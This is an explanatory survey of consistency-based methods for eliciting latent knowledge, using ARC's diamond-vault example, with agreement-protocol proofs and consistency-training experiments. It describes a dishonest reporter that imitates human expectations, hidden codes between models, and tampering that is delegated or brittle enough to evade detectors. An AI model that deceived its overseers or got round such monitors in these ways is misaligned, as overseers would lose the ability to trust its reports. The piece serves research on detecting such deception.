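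The computationally demanding step is finding out whether people expect safe-looking footage too often or too rarely, which determines which way to push. The obvious method is to run the predictor on several similar inputs, which is slow when the predictor is huge, but a smaller model might reveal the same human errors. In the paper's example, this intermediate model is twice the size of the human's model, while the predictor is a trillion times the size. The reporter could run the intermediate model many times and still use far less computation than a direct translator.

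Christiano and colleagues did not write out the cheating method in full or verify that it would achieve a low loss, and the intermediate model is an assumption. They call the general argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may give direct translation a large computational advantage. They would also be satisfied with a check that forced even a dishonest reporter to do some direct translation internally, because it might be possible to extract that part.

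Deciding what counts as inconsistent is also a problem. People have mistaken expectations about the world, and an honest reporter will sometimes violate them, but a check that tolerates every such violation is useless. Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking instead why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is, whereas a human simulator's answers are consistent largely because it searches for a consistent explanation of the footage. The researchers admitted that they could not yet say precisely what a "reason" for consistency is.

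### Listening to any reporter that raises an alarm

Some entrants in the contest proposed training many reporters, on different data or with different random seeds, and keeping the ones that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center objected that this can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If training favours a particular kind of human simulator, many of the reporters will be that kind, and selecting for agreement will favour them further.

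Christiano and colleagues would use a group of reporters in the opposite way, treating an action as problematic if any one of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that works well on familiar nights but fails on unfamiliar ones has most likely become something like a human simulator, which misses tampering that a person would miss. If one reporter reports tampering where a person would not, it is therefore more likely to be right than the others, even if outnumbered.

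This reasoning fails if training rewards any of the reporters for raising alarms or merely for being different. Such a reporter might raise an alarm on an ordinary night, so a lone alarm would no longer be a sign of hidden tampering. The variety has to come from honest attempts to train a good reporter. Christiano and colleagues suggest varying the data, the network architectures, the optimisation algorithms and the penalties for complexity or slowness. With many reporters, one bad choice, such as a penalty that happens to favour human simulators, does not ruin the whole group.

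This rule increases false alarms. If 20 reporters each raise a false alarm on 1 percent of nights, independently of one another, there will be at least one false alarm on about 18 percent of nights. If their false alarms coincide, fewer nights are affected, but then their misses probably coincide too. If all 20 are human simulators, none of them reports a theft that a person could not notice. At least one reporter has to be something like a direct translator to catch such a theft, and the original problem was how to produce even one.

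A detector can be seen as a narrow reporter that answers only one question. Christiano and colleagues note that a trustworthy answer to even one question would help, because developers could then train a general reporter to agree with the narrow one. This is probably the best argument for training a reporter to agree with a detector, but it requires a trustworthy detector. Restricting a reporter to one question does not guarantee that it is trustworthy, because in a large enough predictor, translating the answer to that question may still be harder than imitating a person.

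### Rewarding a reporter for being useful to a second model

Rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state would not necessarily make the answers more truthful. The reward would work against a human simulator, which ignores everything in that state except the actions and footage. But a bad reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

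According to the Alignment Research Center, many entrants therefore proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second model with a separate task, most often guessing the predictor's internal activations. Random variation in the answers should help little, especially if the second model has limited computing power, while a direct translator's answers carry information about the predictor's state in a simple form.

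The answers can be informative without being true. The reporter and the second model may develop a private code in which the wording of an answer, or the choice between two answers that people cannot check, stands for something else. The second model would then decode answers that people would take as claims about the vault. The center considered this kind of hidden channel almost always available, so it gave only an honorable mention to proposals that such a channel could defeat.

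Entrants suggested two main remedies. One was to limit how much the wording can vary, for example by allowing only a few possible answers. The other was to impose consistency constraints, so that if the reporter makes up one uncertain answer, it has to adjust every related answer to match. This may make a private convention much harder to compute.

However, the constraints apply only where facts are connected. In the center's extreme example, a reporter could freely vary its answers about the dark side of the moon without contradicting anything, because what happens there has almost no bearing on the vault. Leaving out irrelevant questions would fix that case, but many relevant details are also unconstrained. When people think tampering is possible, the footage no longer establishes what is actually happening, and several complete accounts fit it equally well. The reporter's choice among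 those accounts can carry the code, and even its answer to whether anyone tampered could be part of the code.

The center admitted that encoding information in whole consistent stories might not be practical. It counted the claim that this could be done as a substantive extra assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that failed only under that assumption. The consistency constraints thus made the counterexample harder to construct but did not rule it out.

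A detector and a reporter trained together could have the same problem if the reward depends only on how well they work together. A flag could come to mean whatever helps the other component, and their outputs would still satisfy the consistency relation. Outside evidence has to tie the flag to actual tampering.

### Tampering done by halves

The last proposal applies consistency to the sensors instead of the reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* starts from the observation that sensor readings are normally consistent because they show the same world, but after successful tampering they are consistent because someone designed a coherent but false picture.

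The center hoped that a detector could distinguish these two mechanisms inside the predictor, but it was not sure that this is always possible. It compared the problem to Fermat's test for prime numbers, which picks a number a smaller than n and checks whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves the remainder a. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do some numbers that are not prime, such as 561. Someone who knew only this test could not tell the two kinds of number apart. Better tests exist, so this is not a real counterexample, and the center did not know of one. But if tampering were as hard to distinguish as these numbers are with Fermat's test alone, no efficient detector would exist, and no reward could train a reporter to answer honestly.

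Even a detector that recognises unusual mechanisms would have trouble with ones that are new but harmless. A former researcher at the center gives the example of a robber who sends in a swarm of tiny robots, which the vault's AI shoots down with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the training examples, so the detector might well flag it.

The center therefore looked for a property more specific to tampering. One idea was that tampering is fragile. If an AI defends the diamond honestly and someone deletes half of its planned actions, the robber may succeed, in which case every camera will show an empty pedestal. If the AI plans to hack two cameras and someone deletes one of the hacks, one camera will show a diamond and the other will not. A powerful predictor could forecast the footage for many partial versions of a plan, and the plan would count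 as suspicious if any version led to contradictory footage.

The former researcher thought this idea was clever but had several objections. One is that a plan can have a huge number of partial versions. A plan with 50 actions has 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about a quadrillion. This did not worry the researcher much, because an efficient search might be enough. In the example with two cameras, if each hack is deleted with probability one half, exactly one remains half the time, so a few random trials would probably expose the plan. A plan would be harder to catch if only a few of its subsets exposed it.

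A more serious difficulty is that the AI might delegate the tampering, by hiring people or building another AI to do it. Deleting the instruction to delegate prevents all of the tampering and keeping it prevents none, so no partial version of the plan produces contradictory footage. One could instead delete parts of the explanation for the footage, such as the fact that the hired people will hack the second camera, but nobody has worked out how to do this. An honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity staying constant, and it is unclear what footage the predictor should forecast if that fact were deleted.

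The Alignment Research Center is generally reluctant to reject an approach because of delegated tampering. It argues that separate measures can often deal with such cases, so a method that works without outside helpers may be worth extending to cases that involve them, though any full solution has to handle those cases eventually.

An outside attacker causes the opposite error. If the robber tries to hack every camera and the AI honestly defends them all, deleting half of the AI's defensive actions leaves some cameras working and others hacked. The footage is then contradictory, so the test flags an honest plan. According to the former researcher, the center acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

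The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes another way for tampering to escape such a test, although it argues against a slightly different idea, that hidden tampering should resemble visible tampering. An AI first computes a short code from its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if its actions do not match the code. Changing one later action then stops the AI before it tampers with anything. Deleting an action would do the same, so the partial plan would lead to an ordinary theft in plain view of every camera. This is far-fetched, but the center adds that some plans may be brittle for the more mundane reason that early actions have to prepare for later ones.

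### How much a possible failure proves

The Alignment Research Center claims only that the failures it describes are possible and explicitly does not estimate their probability. One such failure is enough to show that passing a consistency check does not guarantee honest answers, but not how often training would produce a reporter that cheats. That depends on which reporters training tends to find, and the breaker is free to assume the least favourable case.

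The counterexamples also do not prove that the problem is unsolvable. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. He and his colleagues wrote that if they had to handle a powerful AI at short notice, they would still combine many reporters with the strongest consistency checks they could find. They thought it plausible that this would work in practice on the kind of predictor described here, but expected it to fail for large models that do their own optimisation.

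Most of the counterexamples to training methods also assume that imitating a person takes less work than translating what the predictor represents. Translation may be easier if the predictor is small or already uses human concepts. A consistency penalty could then help select the direct translator, though it would not guarantee that result.

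## Convergence proofs for exchanging predictions until two models agree

Economists and computer scientists have proved that agreement protocols, in which two predictors take turns revising their predictions, end in agreement. Under further conditions, the exchange also makes the predictions more accurate. For simplicity, suppose both components state the probability that the diamond is gone, so that they agree when their numbers are close.

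### Agreement between ideal reasoners

The oldest result is Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. It concerns two ideal Bayesian reasoners, who start with a probability for every possible situation (the prior) and update it exactly as the laws of probability require. They share a correct prior but may have observed different things. Aumann proved that if each knows the probability the other now gives to some event, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, then the two probabilities must be equal.

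The theorem doesn't explain how two reasoners would come to know all this about each other. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis supplied a procedure in 1982, in which the reasoners take turns stating their current probabilities. If the number of possible situations is finite, they agree after a finite number of rounds.

An example shows how a bare number can carry information. Suppose there are nine equally likely kinds of night, numbered 1 to 9, and thieves come only on kinds 3 and 4. The detector can tell whether the night is in group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The reporter can tell whether it is in group 1–4, group 5–8 or a group containing only 9. Each knows how the other groups the nights. Tonight is kind 1.

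1. The detector knows that the night is of kind 1, 2 or 3, so it states a probability of 1/3.
2. The reporter knows that the night is of kind 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it states 1/2.
3. The detector repeats 1/3. If its group had been 4–6, the reporter's answer would have told it that the night was of kind 4, and it would have stated 1.
4. The reporter can therefore rule out kind 4, and it also states 1/3.

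Neither component described its observations, but the reporter still gained information when the detector did not change its prediction. The components agree because they share a prior, but the number they agree on is accurate only if the prior is correct. If both assumed that thieves come on kinds 3 and 4, but thieves actually came on kinds 1 and 2, the components would go through the same steps and agree on 1/3 when the right answer was 2/3.

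In the procedure of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, the number of rounds can grow with the number of possible situations, which may be enormous. Aaronson removed this dependence in 2005 by proving that the estimates of two Bayesians with a common prior come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages, however complicated the prior is. The Bayesians must still compute the right probabilities. According to Collina and colleagues, Aaronson's method for computing them calls a subroutine that may itself be very hard to run, and the number of calls grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε. A trained network also has no explicit prior to use in this computation.

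### Replacing the prior with a track record

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* replaces the prior with a requirement that each party have a good record of past predictions. Its two parties are a predictive model and a human, such as a doctor, but the mathematics is the same for both, so a detector and a reporter can replace them. Every night, the detector and reporter read their inputs and take turns stating probabilities until the latest two differ by no more than ε. Both then learn whether the diamond was gone.

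Collina and colleagues require a property that they call *conversation calibration*. A component has to be calibrated separately for each round and for each prediction that it might be replying to. For every round k and all values v and v′,

among nights on which the other component has just stated v′ and this one replies v in round k, the diamond is gone on a fraction v

Collina and colleagues sort the other component's predictions into narrow ranges and allow a small error that shrinks as the number of nights grows. A Bayesian with a correct prior would meet a stricter condition, because its predictions would be right on average given the whole conversation so far. Conversation calibration depends only on the last message and the reply, which keeps the number of cases small enough to check.

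Suppose ε is 0.1, and on 200 nights the reporter opens with 20 percent and the detector replies with 50 percent. Since the detector is conversation-calibrated, the diamond must be gone on about 100 of those nights. Over all 200 nights, the reporter's mean squared error is 0.34 and the detector's is 0.25. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between 0.2 and 0.5. In general, replacing a constant prediction with the true average lowers the mean squared error by the square of the distance between them.

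The reporter goes next and may be able to use its own input to split the 200 nights, assuming these are the only ones on which the detector predicted 50 percent. Suppose it predicts 42 percent on 150 of them and 74 percent on the other 50. Calibration again requires these predictions to be right on average, so there must be 63 thefts in the larger group and 37 in the smaller. On the 150 nights, the two components' predictions are within 0.1 of each other and the exchange ends. On the other 50, they differ by 0.24, so the mean squared error on those nights falls by about a further 0.058, and the detector predicts next.

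Every conversation that continues therefore does so because the latest reply differed from the previous one by at least ε, and every such reply lowers the error by at least ε² on average. Over all nights, this gives

drop in mean squared error in one round ≥ ε² × share of nights on which the conversation continues

As long as at least a fraction δ of the conversations are still going, each round lowers the mean squared error by at least ε²δ. The error starts at no more than one and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. With ε = δ = 0.1, the components come within 0.1 of each other on at least 90 percent of nights after at most 1,000 rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound, even though neither component has a prior.

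The same inequality explains why longer conversations come with larger gains in accuracy. If a share of at least δ of the conversations reaches round k, the mean squared error over all nights is by then at least kε²δ lower than that of either component's opening predictions. With ε = δ = 0.1, a hundred rounds reduce the error by at least 0.1. This is a large reduction, since a component that always answers "50 percent" has an error of 0.25. A component that starts at 0.25 can't have a tenth of its conversations last more than 250 rounds, because no error would be left to remove. The gain is an average over many nights, so one long conversation doesn't show that its final prediction is good. If the two components agree immediately, the theorem guarantees almost no improvement, whether both are right or both are wrong.

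These figures hold in the limit of very many nights. For a finite number, Collina and colleagues give a bound of 2/(ε²δ) rounds, once the number of nights is on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³). At ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 2,000 rounds and the number of nights required is a billion before constant factors. A spam filter might see that many labelled cases, but a vault will not. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the inputs and outcomes, so easier data may need far fewer cases.

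A developer can make any existing model conversation-calibrated against any partner, even an erratic one. The model's prediction serves as its opening statement. In later rounds, small routines choose the replies, one for each combination of round and range in which the other party's last prediction may fall. Each routine bases its choice on a running tally of how far predictions at each level have turned out too high or too low, which it updates when the night's outcome arrives. Fast agreement and the gain in accuracy still require both parties to be calibrated.

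Collina and colleagues extend the result to parties that exchange only recommended actions, such as "block the plan" or "let it run", which matters because many detectors output a flag, not a probability. The parties agree once each one's recommendation is, by the other's forecast, within ε of the best available action. This takes at most about 1/(εδ) rounds on a 1 − δ share of days, or 100 rounds at the values above. They also extend the protocol to more than two parties, such as one reporter and several detectors. The reporter must then be calibrated towards each detector, but the detectors only towards the reporter. The bound on the total number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of parties.

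They also recover the older theorems. A Bayesian with a correct prior is automatically conversation-calibrated over a long series of nights drawn from that prior. Such a reasoner learns nothing new from earlier nights, so every conversation in the series has the same distribution of lengths, and a bound that holds for most nights holds with high probability for a single one. With probability 1 − δ, two such reasoners will agree on one night after at most 3/(ε²δ) messages, without observing any outcome. In these proofs, either a correct prior or a long record of outcomes ensures that the numbers the parties state are right on average.

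### Pooling different information

Two parties can agree without having pooled everything they know. For example, suppose the weight sensor and the camera each give one of two equally likely readings, and the diamond is gone exactly when the readings differ. A detector that sees only the weight and a reporter that sees only the camera will both predict a 50 percent chance that it is gone, whatever their readings are. They agree immediately and stop, although the two readings together would show whether the diamond is gone. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use the abstract form of this example to explain why their earlier agreement theorem was not enough.

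The case is artificial, but tampering could plausibly look like it. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica, the weight and the picture may each be normal, and the only trace may be a mismatch between them, such as a stone that looks slightly too large for its weight.

*Collaborative Prediction* gives a condition under which two parties with different features (measured properties of an input) will end up with predictions as good as those of a single learner that sees all the features. The condition, called weak learning, relates three sets of models: those the detector can fit, those the reporter can fit, and a joint set that uses both parties' features. Each party's set might be, for example, all linear formulas in its own features. If some joint model predicts the outcome better than a constant does, then at least one party must have a model in its own set that also beats the constant,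 if only slightly. This must hold for every possible distribution of the data, so it also holds within any subset of nights.

For all the nights on which the parties settle on 30 percent, the protocol makes each party compare that prediction with its own models, and the prediction passes only if none of them would have done better on those nights. If a joint model could do better there, then by the weak-learning condition one of the parties would have a model that also does better than a constant prediction on those nights, and the agreed prediction would have failed the comparison. So no joint model can beat the agreed prediction by much.

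Linear formulas satisfy the condition. If a weighted sum of all the features is correlated with the outcome, at least one party's part of the sum must be too. Two parties that fit linear formulas to their own features can therefore match the best linear formula on all the features combined, up to an average error that approaches zero as the number of days grows. The two sensors that matter only when they differ violate the condition, because neither reading alone helps predict the outcome.

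Collina and colleagues also prove that the conversation is necessary. In one of their constructions, the best predictor for each party and the best joint predictor are all linear, yet no way of combining the parties' first predictions does as well as the joint predictor. So a system that only compares or averages the two components' first predictions may lose information that further rounds would reveal. Their setting is roughly the reverse of co-training, where each party's features suffice on their own and labels are scarce.

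Researchers have since studied the same question for larger groups. Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2026) introduced a model in which agents form a network without loops. Each agent sees some of the features and the predictions of the agents before it, called its parents. It fits the best linear formula to these inputs and passes on only its own prediction. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to design such a network when each agent sees one feature and has a limited number of parents.

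If every agent has a single parent, the network is a chain. For three or more features, no finite chain matches the best overall linear formula on every kind of data, even if the designer knows the data in advance. In the worst case, the remaining error falls only in proportion to one over the chain's length. Bateni and colleagues prove this with three features that consist mostly of the same random disturbance. Only the right combination of all three cancels the disturbance and leaves the small part that predicts the outcome, and an agent that sees one feature and one number from its predecessor cannot cancel it cleanly.

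If each agent has two parents, a suitable network reproduces the best overall formula exactly for any data. For d features, this takes on the order of d² agents, with a longest path on the order of d log d, or d if the designer knows the data. Passing on one number at a time can therefore be enough, but a feature that is useful only in combination with others is easily lost. The agents do not need to see each other's features, but each has to fit its formula to the true outcome.

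### When both components read the same input

A detector and a reporter often read the same footage or the same activations. Two Bayesians in that position with a common prior would have nothing to discuss, because, as Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, the same prior and the same observations immediately give the same probabilities. The goal in *Collaborative Prediction* is also much less useful here. If both parties have the same features, either could in principle learn the best predictor that uses those features without the other, so an exchange adds no information about the vault.

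Exchanging predictions can still remove errors when both models receive the same input, because trained networks do not extract all the information in their input and two networks may miss different parts of it. The bound on conversation length does not require the parties to see different inputs, so calibrated disagreements still lower the error in this case. But the improvement comes from better use of the input and the recorded outcomes, and a developer might achieve the same improvement by training one of the components for longer.

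Roth and colleagues designed an algorithm, Reconcile, that fits this case. It takes two models that give probabilities for the same yes-or-no question about the same inputs, together with labelled data that neither model used in training. The models do not converse. The algorithm finds where they disagree and lets the data decide which one to change:

1. Collect the inputs on which the two predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if these make up less than a share α of all inputs.
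2. Divide them into the inputs on which model A's prediction is higher and those on which model B's is higher.
3. For each of the two groups, compare each model's average prediction with the actual rate of the event.
4. Of the four comparisons, pick the one for which the share of inputs in the group times the squared gap is largest. Shift that model's predictions on that group by the gap, and return to step 1.

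Suppose model A predicts higher than model B on 20 percent of cases, averaging 0.80 to B's 0.50, and the event happens in 55 percent of those cases. On average, A is too high by 0.25 and B is too low by 0.05. The score for changing A is 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125, and the score for changing B is 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005. If neither score in the other group is larger than 0.0125, the algorithm lowers A's prediction by 0.25 on each of these cases.

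The score is also exactly the amount by which A's mean squared error falls. For a single case with prediction f and outcome y, adding a shift Δ changes the squared error from (f − y)² to (f + Δ − y)², a reduction of

2Δ(y − f) − Δ²

The average of y − f over the group is Δ, because the algorithm chose the shift to equal that average. The average reduction is therefore 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ², which here is 0.0625. The group contains a fifth of all cases, so A's overall error falls by 0.0125. Model A now averages 0.55 on the group, close to B's 0.50. The two can still differ on individual cases, and a later step would detect those differences.

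Steps like this can't go on forever. As long as the models differ by more than ε on a share α of inputs, one of the two groups contains at least half of that share. The models' averages on that group are at least ε apart, so at least one of them is off by ε/2 or more from the actual rate, wherever that rate lies. Correcting it lowers that model's mean squared error by at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

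The algorithm rounds its shifts to a grid, which can remove up to half of this reduction in error, so Roth and colleagues guarantee a reduction of at least αε²/16 per step. Neither model's error can fall below zero, so there can be at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two initial errors in steps. If α and ε are both 0.1 and each model starts with an error of 0.2, the limit is 6,400 steps. This limit is pessimistic, as the step in the example reduced the error by 200 times the guaranteed minimum.

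Two training runs of the same network can produce equally accurate models that disagree on many inputs. Roth and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events, a large disagreement proves that at least one of the models can be improved, and identifies a group of inputs on which to improve it. The improved model may no longer be one that the original training method could have produced. The amount of labelled data required is on the order of 1/(α³ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of how complicated the models are. At the values above, this comes to 100,000 cases.

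Some disagreements will remain, on up to a share α of inputs. Roth and colleagues suggest giving these cases to a panel of experts, which is practical because there are few of them. In the vault, this would mean an alarm that goes off only for disagreements that remain after reconciliation.

Roth and colleagues say explicitly that they guarantee agreement, not truth. They compare two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50 percent every day. In the other, God picked half of the days at random in advance, and it rains on exactly those. No one can tell the two worlds apart from records of rain alone, and two forecasters who say "50 percent" every day will agree in both. They would have no reason to change their forecasts unless a third forecaster could predict the chosen days, in which case the data would immediately show that the third was more accurate.

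Reconcile therefore misses some errors even when outcomes are available, because it checks only inputs on which the models disagree. If the detector and the reporter both give a 1 percent chance of theft on nights when the thief uses a replica, those nights never enter either group, and the algorithm leaves the error in place even if the labelled data show that the diamond was gone. Conversation calibration does a little better, because it also tests predictions on which the parties agree. If the diamond is gone on 8 percent of the nights that both rate at 1 percent, a calibrated component has to raise its prediction to 8 percent for those nights. The prediction then matches the overall rate of theft, but it still doesn't identify the nights on which thefts happened.

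### Without observed outcomes

All these procedures learn from outcomes. The parties in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* see the true answer at the end of each day, the agents in a network fit their formulas to it, and Reconcile compares averages with it. The vault example, however, assumes that on some nights nobody ever finds out what happened.

Without the figure of 55 percent in the worked step, model A still averages 0.80 on some group of cases and model B averages 0.50, but nothing indicates which should move. An operator could always move A to B's level. The models would then agree perfectly whatever the true rate, but A's error on the group would fall by 0.06 if the true rate is 0.55 and rise by 0.09 if it is 0.80.

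Moving both models to the midpoint of their predictions is safer. On each case, this lowers the average of their two errors by a quarter of the average squared gap between their predictions, whatever the truth is. This follows from the identity about averaged predictions that Eaton and colleagues used. With a constant gap of 0.30, the gain is 0.0225 on that group. The gain doesn't require outcomes, but it is relative to the average of the two models, so the midpoint can still be worse than the better model, as it is when the true rate is 0.80. The proofs that use outcomes give a stronger guarantee, since conversation lowers the error below that of either party's opening predictions. Moving to the midpoint also can't correct an error that both models make, because their predictions already agree.

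Recording what people believe instead of what happened could be worse than having no outcomes at all. Suppose a detector gives a 70 percent probability of theft on each of 100 nights, and thefts occur on 70 of them, but people notice only 5 and record the other 95 nights as safe. The detector's predictions are far too high according to those records, so the routine that enforces conversation calibration will lower them to 5 percent on such nights. This reduces the mean squared error against the records by about 0.42 but increases the error against what happened by the same amount. The theorems all still hold, but they now apply to predicting whether people will notice a theft, which is what the protocol trains the detector to do.

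A developer could instead calibrate the components on nights that people can label correctly and let them exchange predictions on the rest. *Collaborative Prediction* includes a version for this arrangement, in which the parties learn from a fixed set of labelled examples and then exchange predictions about new inputs without seeing their outcomes. The guarantee carries over if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Inputs from nights when a stronger AI runs the vault and tampers in ways that people can't detect come from a different distribution. When one component says "20 percent" and the other replies "50 percent", the predicted event may have happened half the time on the labelled nights but almost never on the others. Without outcomes, the components would go on treating the reply as a correction.

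The Bayesian version doesn't help much either, though it requires no outcomes on the night in question. Components with a shared origin may have something like a common prior, because they learned from the same data. But the accuracy guarantee requires that prior to be correct, and checking this on nights of undetectable tampering would require the missing labels.

The examples in these papers are doctors who consult a model, hospitals that cannot share data, weather forecasts and life insurance, so applying the results to a tampering detector and a reporter is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable for ordinary failures, such as a camera fault that someone will discover the next morning, because the outcomes become known and the components can build up a record. The proofs do not cover language models that exchange arguments, so a reporter that answers in free text would first need a way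 to turn its answers into probabilities or recommended actions.

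## Experiments that train components to agree

Developers can also enforce agreement by adding a disagreement term to the training loss. Let d(x) be the detector's probability of tampering on night x, and r(x) the reporter's probability that the diamond is there, so that the two should add up to one when the cameras show a diamond. Written out in full, the loss is

total loss = detector's error + reporter's error + λ × average of [d(x) + r(x) − 1]²

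The two error terms cover only the labelled nights. The average covers every night on which the cameras show a diamond.

The disagreement term has many useless solutions. Take any rule h that gives each night x a number h(x) between 0 and 1. If the detector outputs h(x) and the reporter outputs 1 − h(x), the disagreement is zero, whether or not h has anything to do with the diamond. If h is always 0, we get the familiar silent detector and a reporter that always outputs "yes". If h is always 0.5, both components output 0.5 every night. If h is whatever the detector computed before this training began, the reporter has only learned to copy the detector.

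Labelled nights act as anchors. They rule out constant answers, because a detector that never flags anything gets the labelled thefts wrong, but they don't determine what the components do on nights unlike the labelled ones. Developers can also add a confidence term, which penalises probabilities near one half. This term rules out a detector that is always undecided, but not one that is always certain that nothing happened.

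Another remedy is to stop the gradient into one component, so that the disagreement term can change only the other. Suppose the detector gives a 70 percent probability of tampering and the reporter gives a 90 percent probability that the diamond is there. These should sum to 100 percent, but their sum is 60 points too high. If the term moves both outputs equally, they end at 40 and 60 percent. If the diamond is gone, this makes the reporter more accurate but the detector less accurate. Stopping the gradient into the detector instead keeps it at 70 percent and moves the reporter to 30. This protects an accurate detector, but if the detector is wrong, the reporter learns its mistake in full. Training a reporter against a detector can make the reporter honest, or it can teach the reporter to give false answers that the detector misses.

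### Several predictions from one image

In computer vision, geometry determines how different descriptions of a scene must fit together. If an object detector finds a ball where a depth estimator finds a flat surface, at least one of them is wrong. *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to predict several such descriptions from a single image, including depth (how far away each point is) and surface normals (which way each surface faces).

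Call the depth network f₁ and the normals network f₂, and let g be a third network that converts depth into normals. With y₁ and y₂ for the correct depth and normals, the loss for an image x is

|f₁(x) − y₁| + |g(f₁(x)) − f₂(x)| + |f₂(x) − y₂|

The middle term is the disagreement between the normals computed from the predicted depth and the normals predicted directly. Training both networks at once is expensive, so Zamir and colleagues replaced this term with something larger but easier to handle. Two predictions can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the correct answer:

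|g(f₁(x)) − f₂(x)| ≤ |g(f₁(x)) − y₂| + |f₂(x) − y₂|

Each term on the right contains only one of the two networks, so they can train separately. In a further step, Zamir and colleagues replaced y₂ with g(y₁), the normals that g computes from the correct depth. The loss for the depth network is then

|f₁(x) − y₁| + |g(f₁(x)) − g(y₁)|

This version doesn't need images with both kinds of label, and a perfect depth prediction has a loss of zero even if g makes mistakes. But the loss no longer includes f₂, and both remaining terms compare the depth network with a label. This removes the useless solutions because the networks no longer learn from each other's unlabelled predictions.

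Zamir and colleagues found that this training made predictions more accurate and improved results on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Learning Multiple Dense Prediction Tasks from Partially Annotated Data* (2021) describes a related method that compares one task's prediction with another task's label. It did better than Zamir and colleagues' method on a standard dataset when both weighted all tasks equally. These results are good evidence that such training can get more out of each label, but much weaker evidence about the vault, where the hope is that agreement can replace labels.

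The inconsistency that remains after training is more relevant, because measuring it requires no labels. A system can predict surface normals directly from the image, or it can first predict something else, such as depth or shading, and convert that into normals. Zamir and colleagues defined a "Consistency Energy" that measures how much the results of these routes vary. Across images, it had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual error, so it accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in error. It was better at recognising unfamiliar images, which had higher energy than familiar ones in 95 percent of pairs. An alarm based on this measure would therefore be quite good at finding unusual nights, but only a rough guide to how wrong the reporter is. It would also miss errors that all the routes share, since the energy is low when they produce the same wrong normals.

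Zamir and colleagues also found that networks that share an internal representation of an image do not automatically make consistent predictions, so a detector and a reporter attached to the same predictor could still disagree.

*Taskology* (2020) describes an experiment closer to the vault. Separate networks learned to predict depth and surface normals from labels on simulated scenes. The experiment used no normals labels for real images. There, a consistency loss penalised the angle between the predicted normals and those computed from the predicted depth. The simulated scenes correspond to the nights that people can label, and the real images to the nights that they can't.

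A consistency penalty can miss errors even when the geometric relation it enforces is exact. *M2H* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty and computes normals from the differences in depth between neighbouring pixels. Adding a metre to every depth changes none of these differences, so a depth map can be wrong everywhere without increasing the penalty. Two networks that predict a flat wall for every image are also perfectly consistent. Only the labelled images rule out such errors, and only to the extent that what the networks learn from them generalises to other images. This is a good reason to score consistency and accuracy separately, as *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) does.

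### Two networks that imitate each other

Deep mutual learning and codistillation apply the disagreement term to two networks with the same task. Each network learns to predict the correct labels and to match the other's output probabilities. Training on the labels prevents the networks from agreeing by giving the same answer to every input. The method is meant to make both networks more accurate, because the probabilities carry information that a label lacks, such as that a truck in a photo looks a little like a car.

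The matching term also makes the two networks more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging them. By the identity that Eaton and colleagues used, averaging two networks removes error equal to a quarter of their disagreement. If each network has an error of 0.10 and their disagreement is 0.04, their average has an error of 0.09. If training cuts the disagreement to 0.01 and leaves the individual errors unchanged, the error of the average rises to 0.0975. Each network's error would have to fall by 0.0075 to compensate. An alarm triggered by disagreement between the two will also go off less often.

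### Answers and the model's own verdict on them

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "what is 7+8?", but when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false, it answered "False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) studied conflicts of this kind in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*. They call a model a generator when it produces an answer and a validator when it judges one. These roles resemble a reporter and a detector, but they share their origin completely because a single model plays both.

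A validator that approves everything would be perfectly consistent with any generator. Li and colleagues prevented this in two ways. On some tasks, they asked the generator for a correct answer half the time and an incorrect one otherwise, and counted a pair as consistent only if the validator's verdict matched the request. On others, the validator had to choose between two texts presented in random order. Guessing gives a score of about 50 percent. GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, scored 60 percent.

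They then trained Alpaca-30B to be more consistent, without any labels:

1. Ask the model for answers, and for verdicts on those answers.
2. Discard every pair in which the verdict does not fit the answer.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the remaining pairs.
4. Use the resulting model to produce new pairs, and repeat.

The table shows averages over six tasks, in percent. The generator's score combines different measures, including GPT-4 ratings on three tasks. The starting consistency is higher than 60 percent mainly because the model now reasoned step by step on the two arithmetic tasks.

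| Round | Consistency | Generator's score | Validator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 65.1 | 63.9 | 79.9 |
| 1 | 85.9 | 76.4 | 87.2 |
| 2 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 88.3 |
| 3 | 94.1 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

Accuracy improved, almost entirely in the first round. Fine-tuning on all pairs, including the inconsistent ones, left consistency at 63.4 percent, so the gain in consistency came from the filter. Li and colleagues explain that an answer is more likely to be correct if both roles support it. In the question-answering task, for example, consistent answers matched the reference answer about 10 percent more often than inconsistent ones. When one role was much stronger than the other, only the weaker one improved. Both improved when they had complementary strengths, which is also when co-training works.

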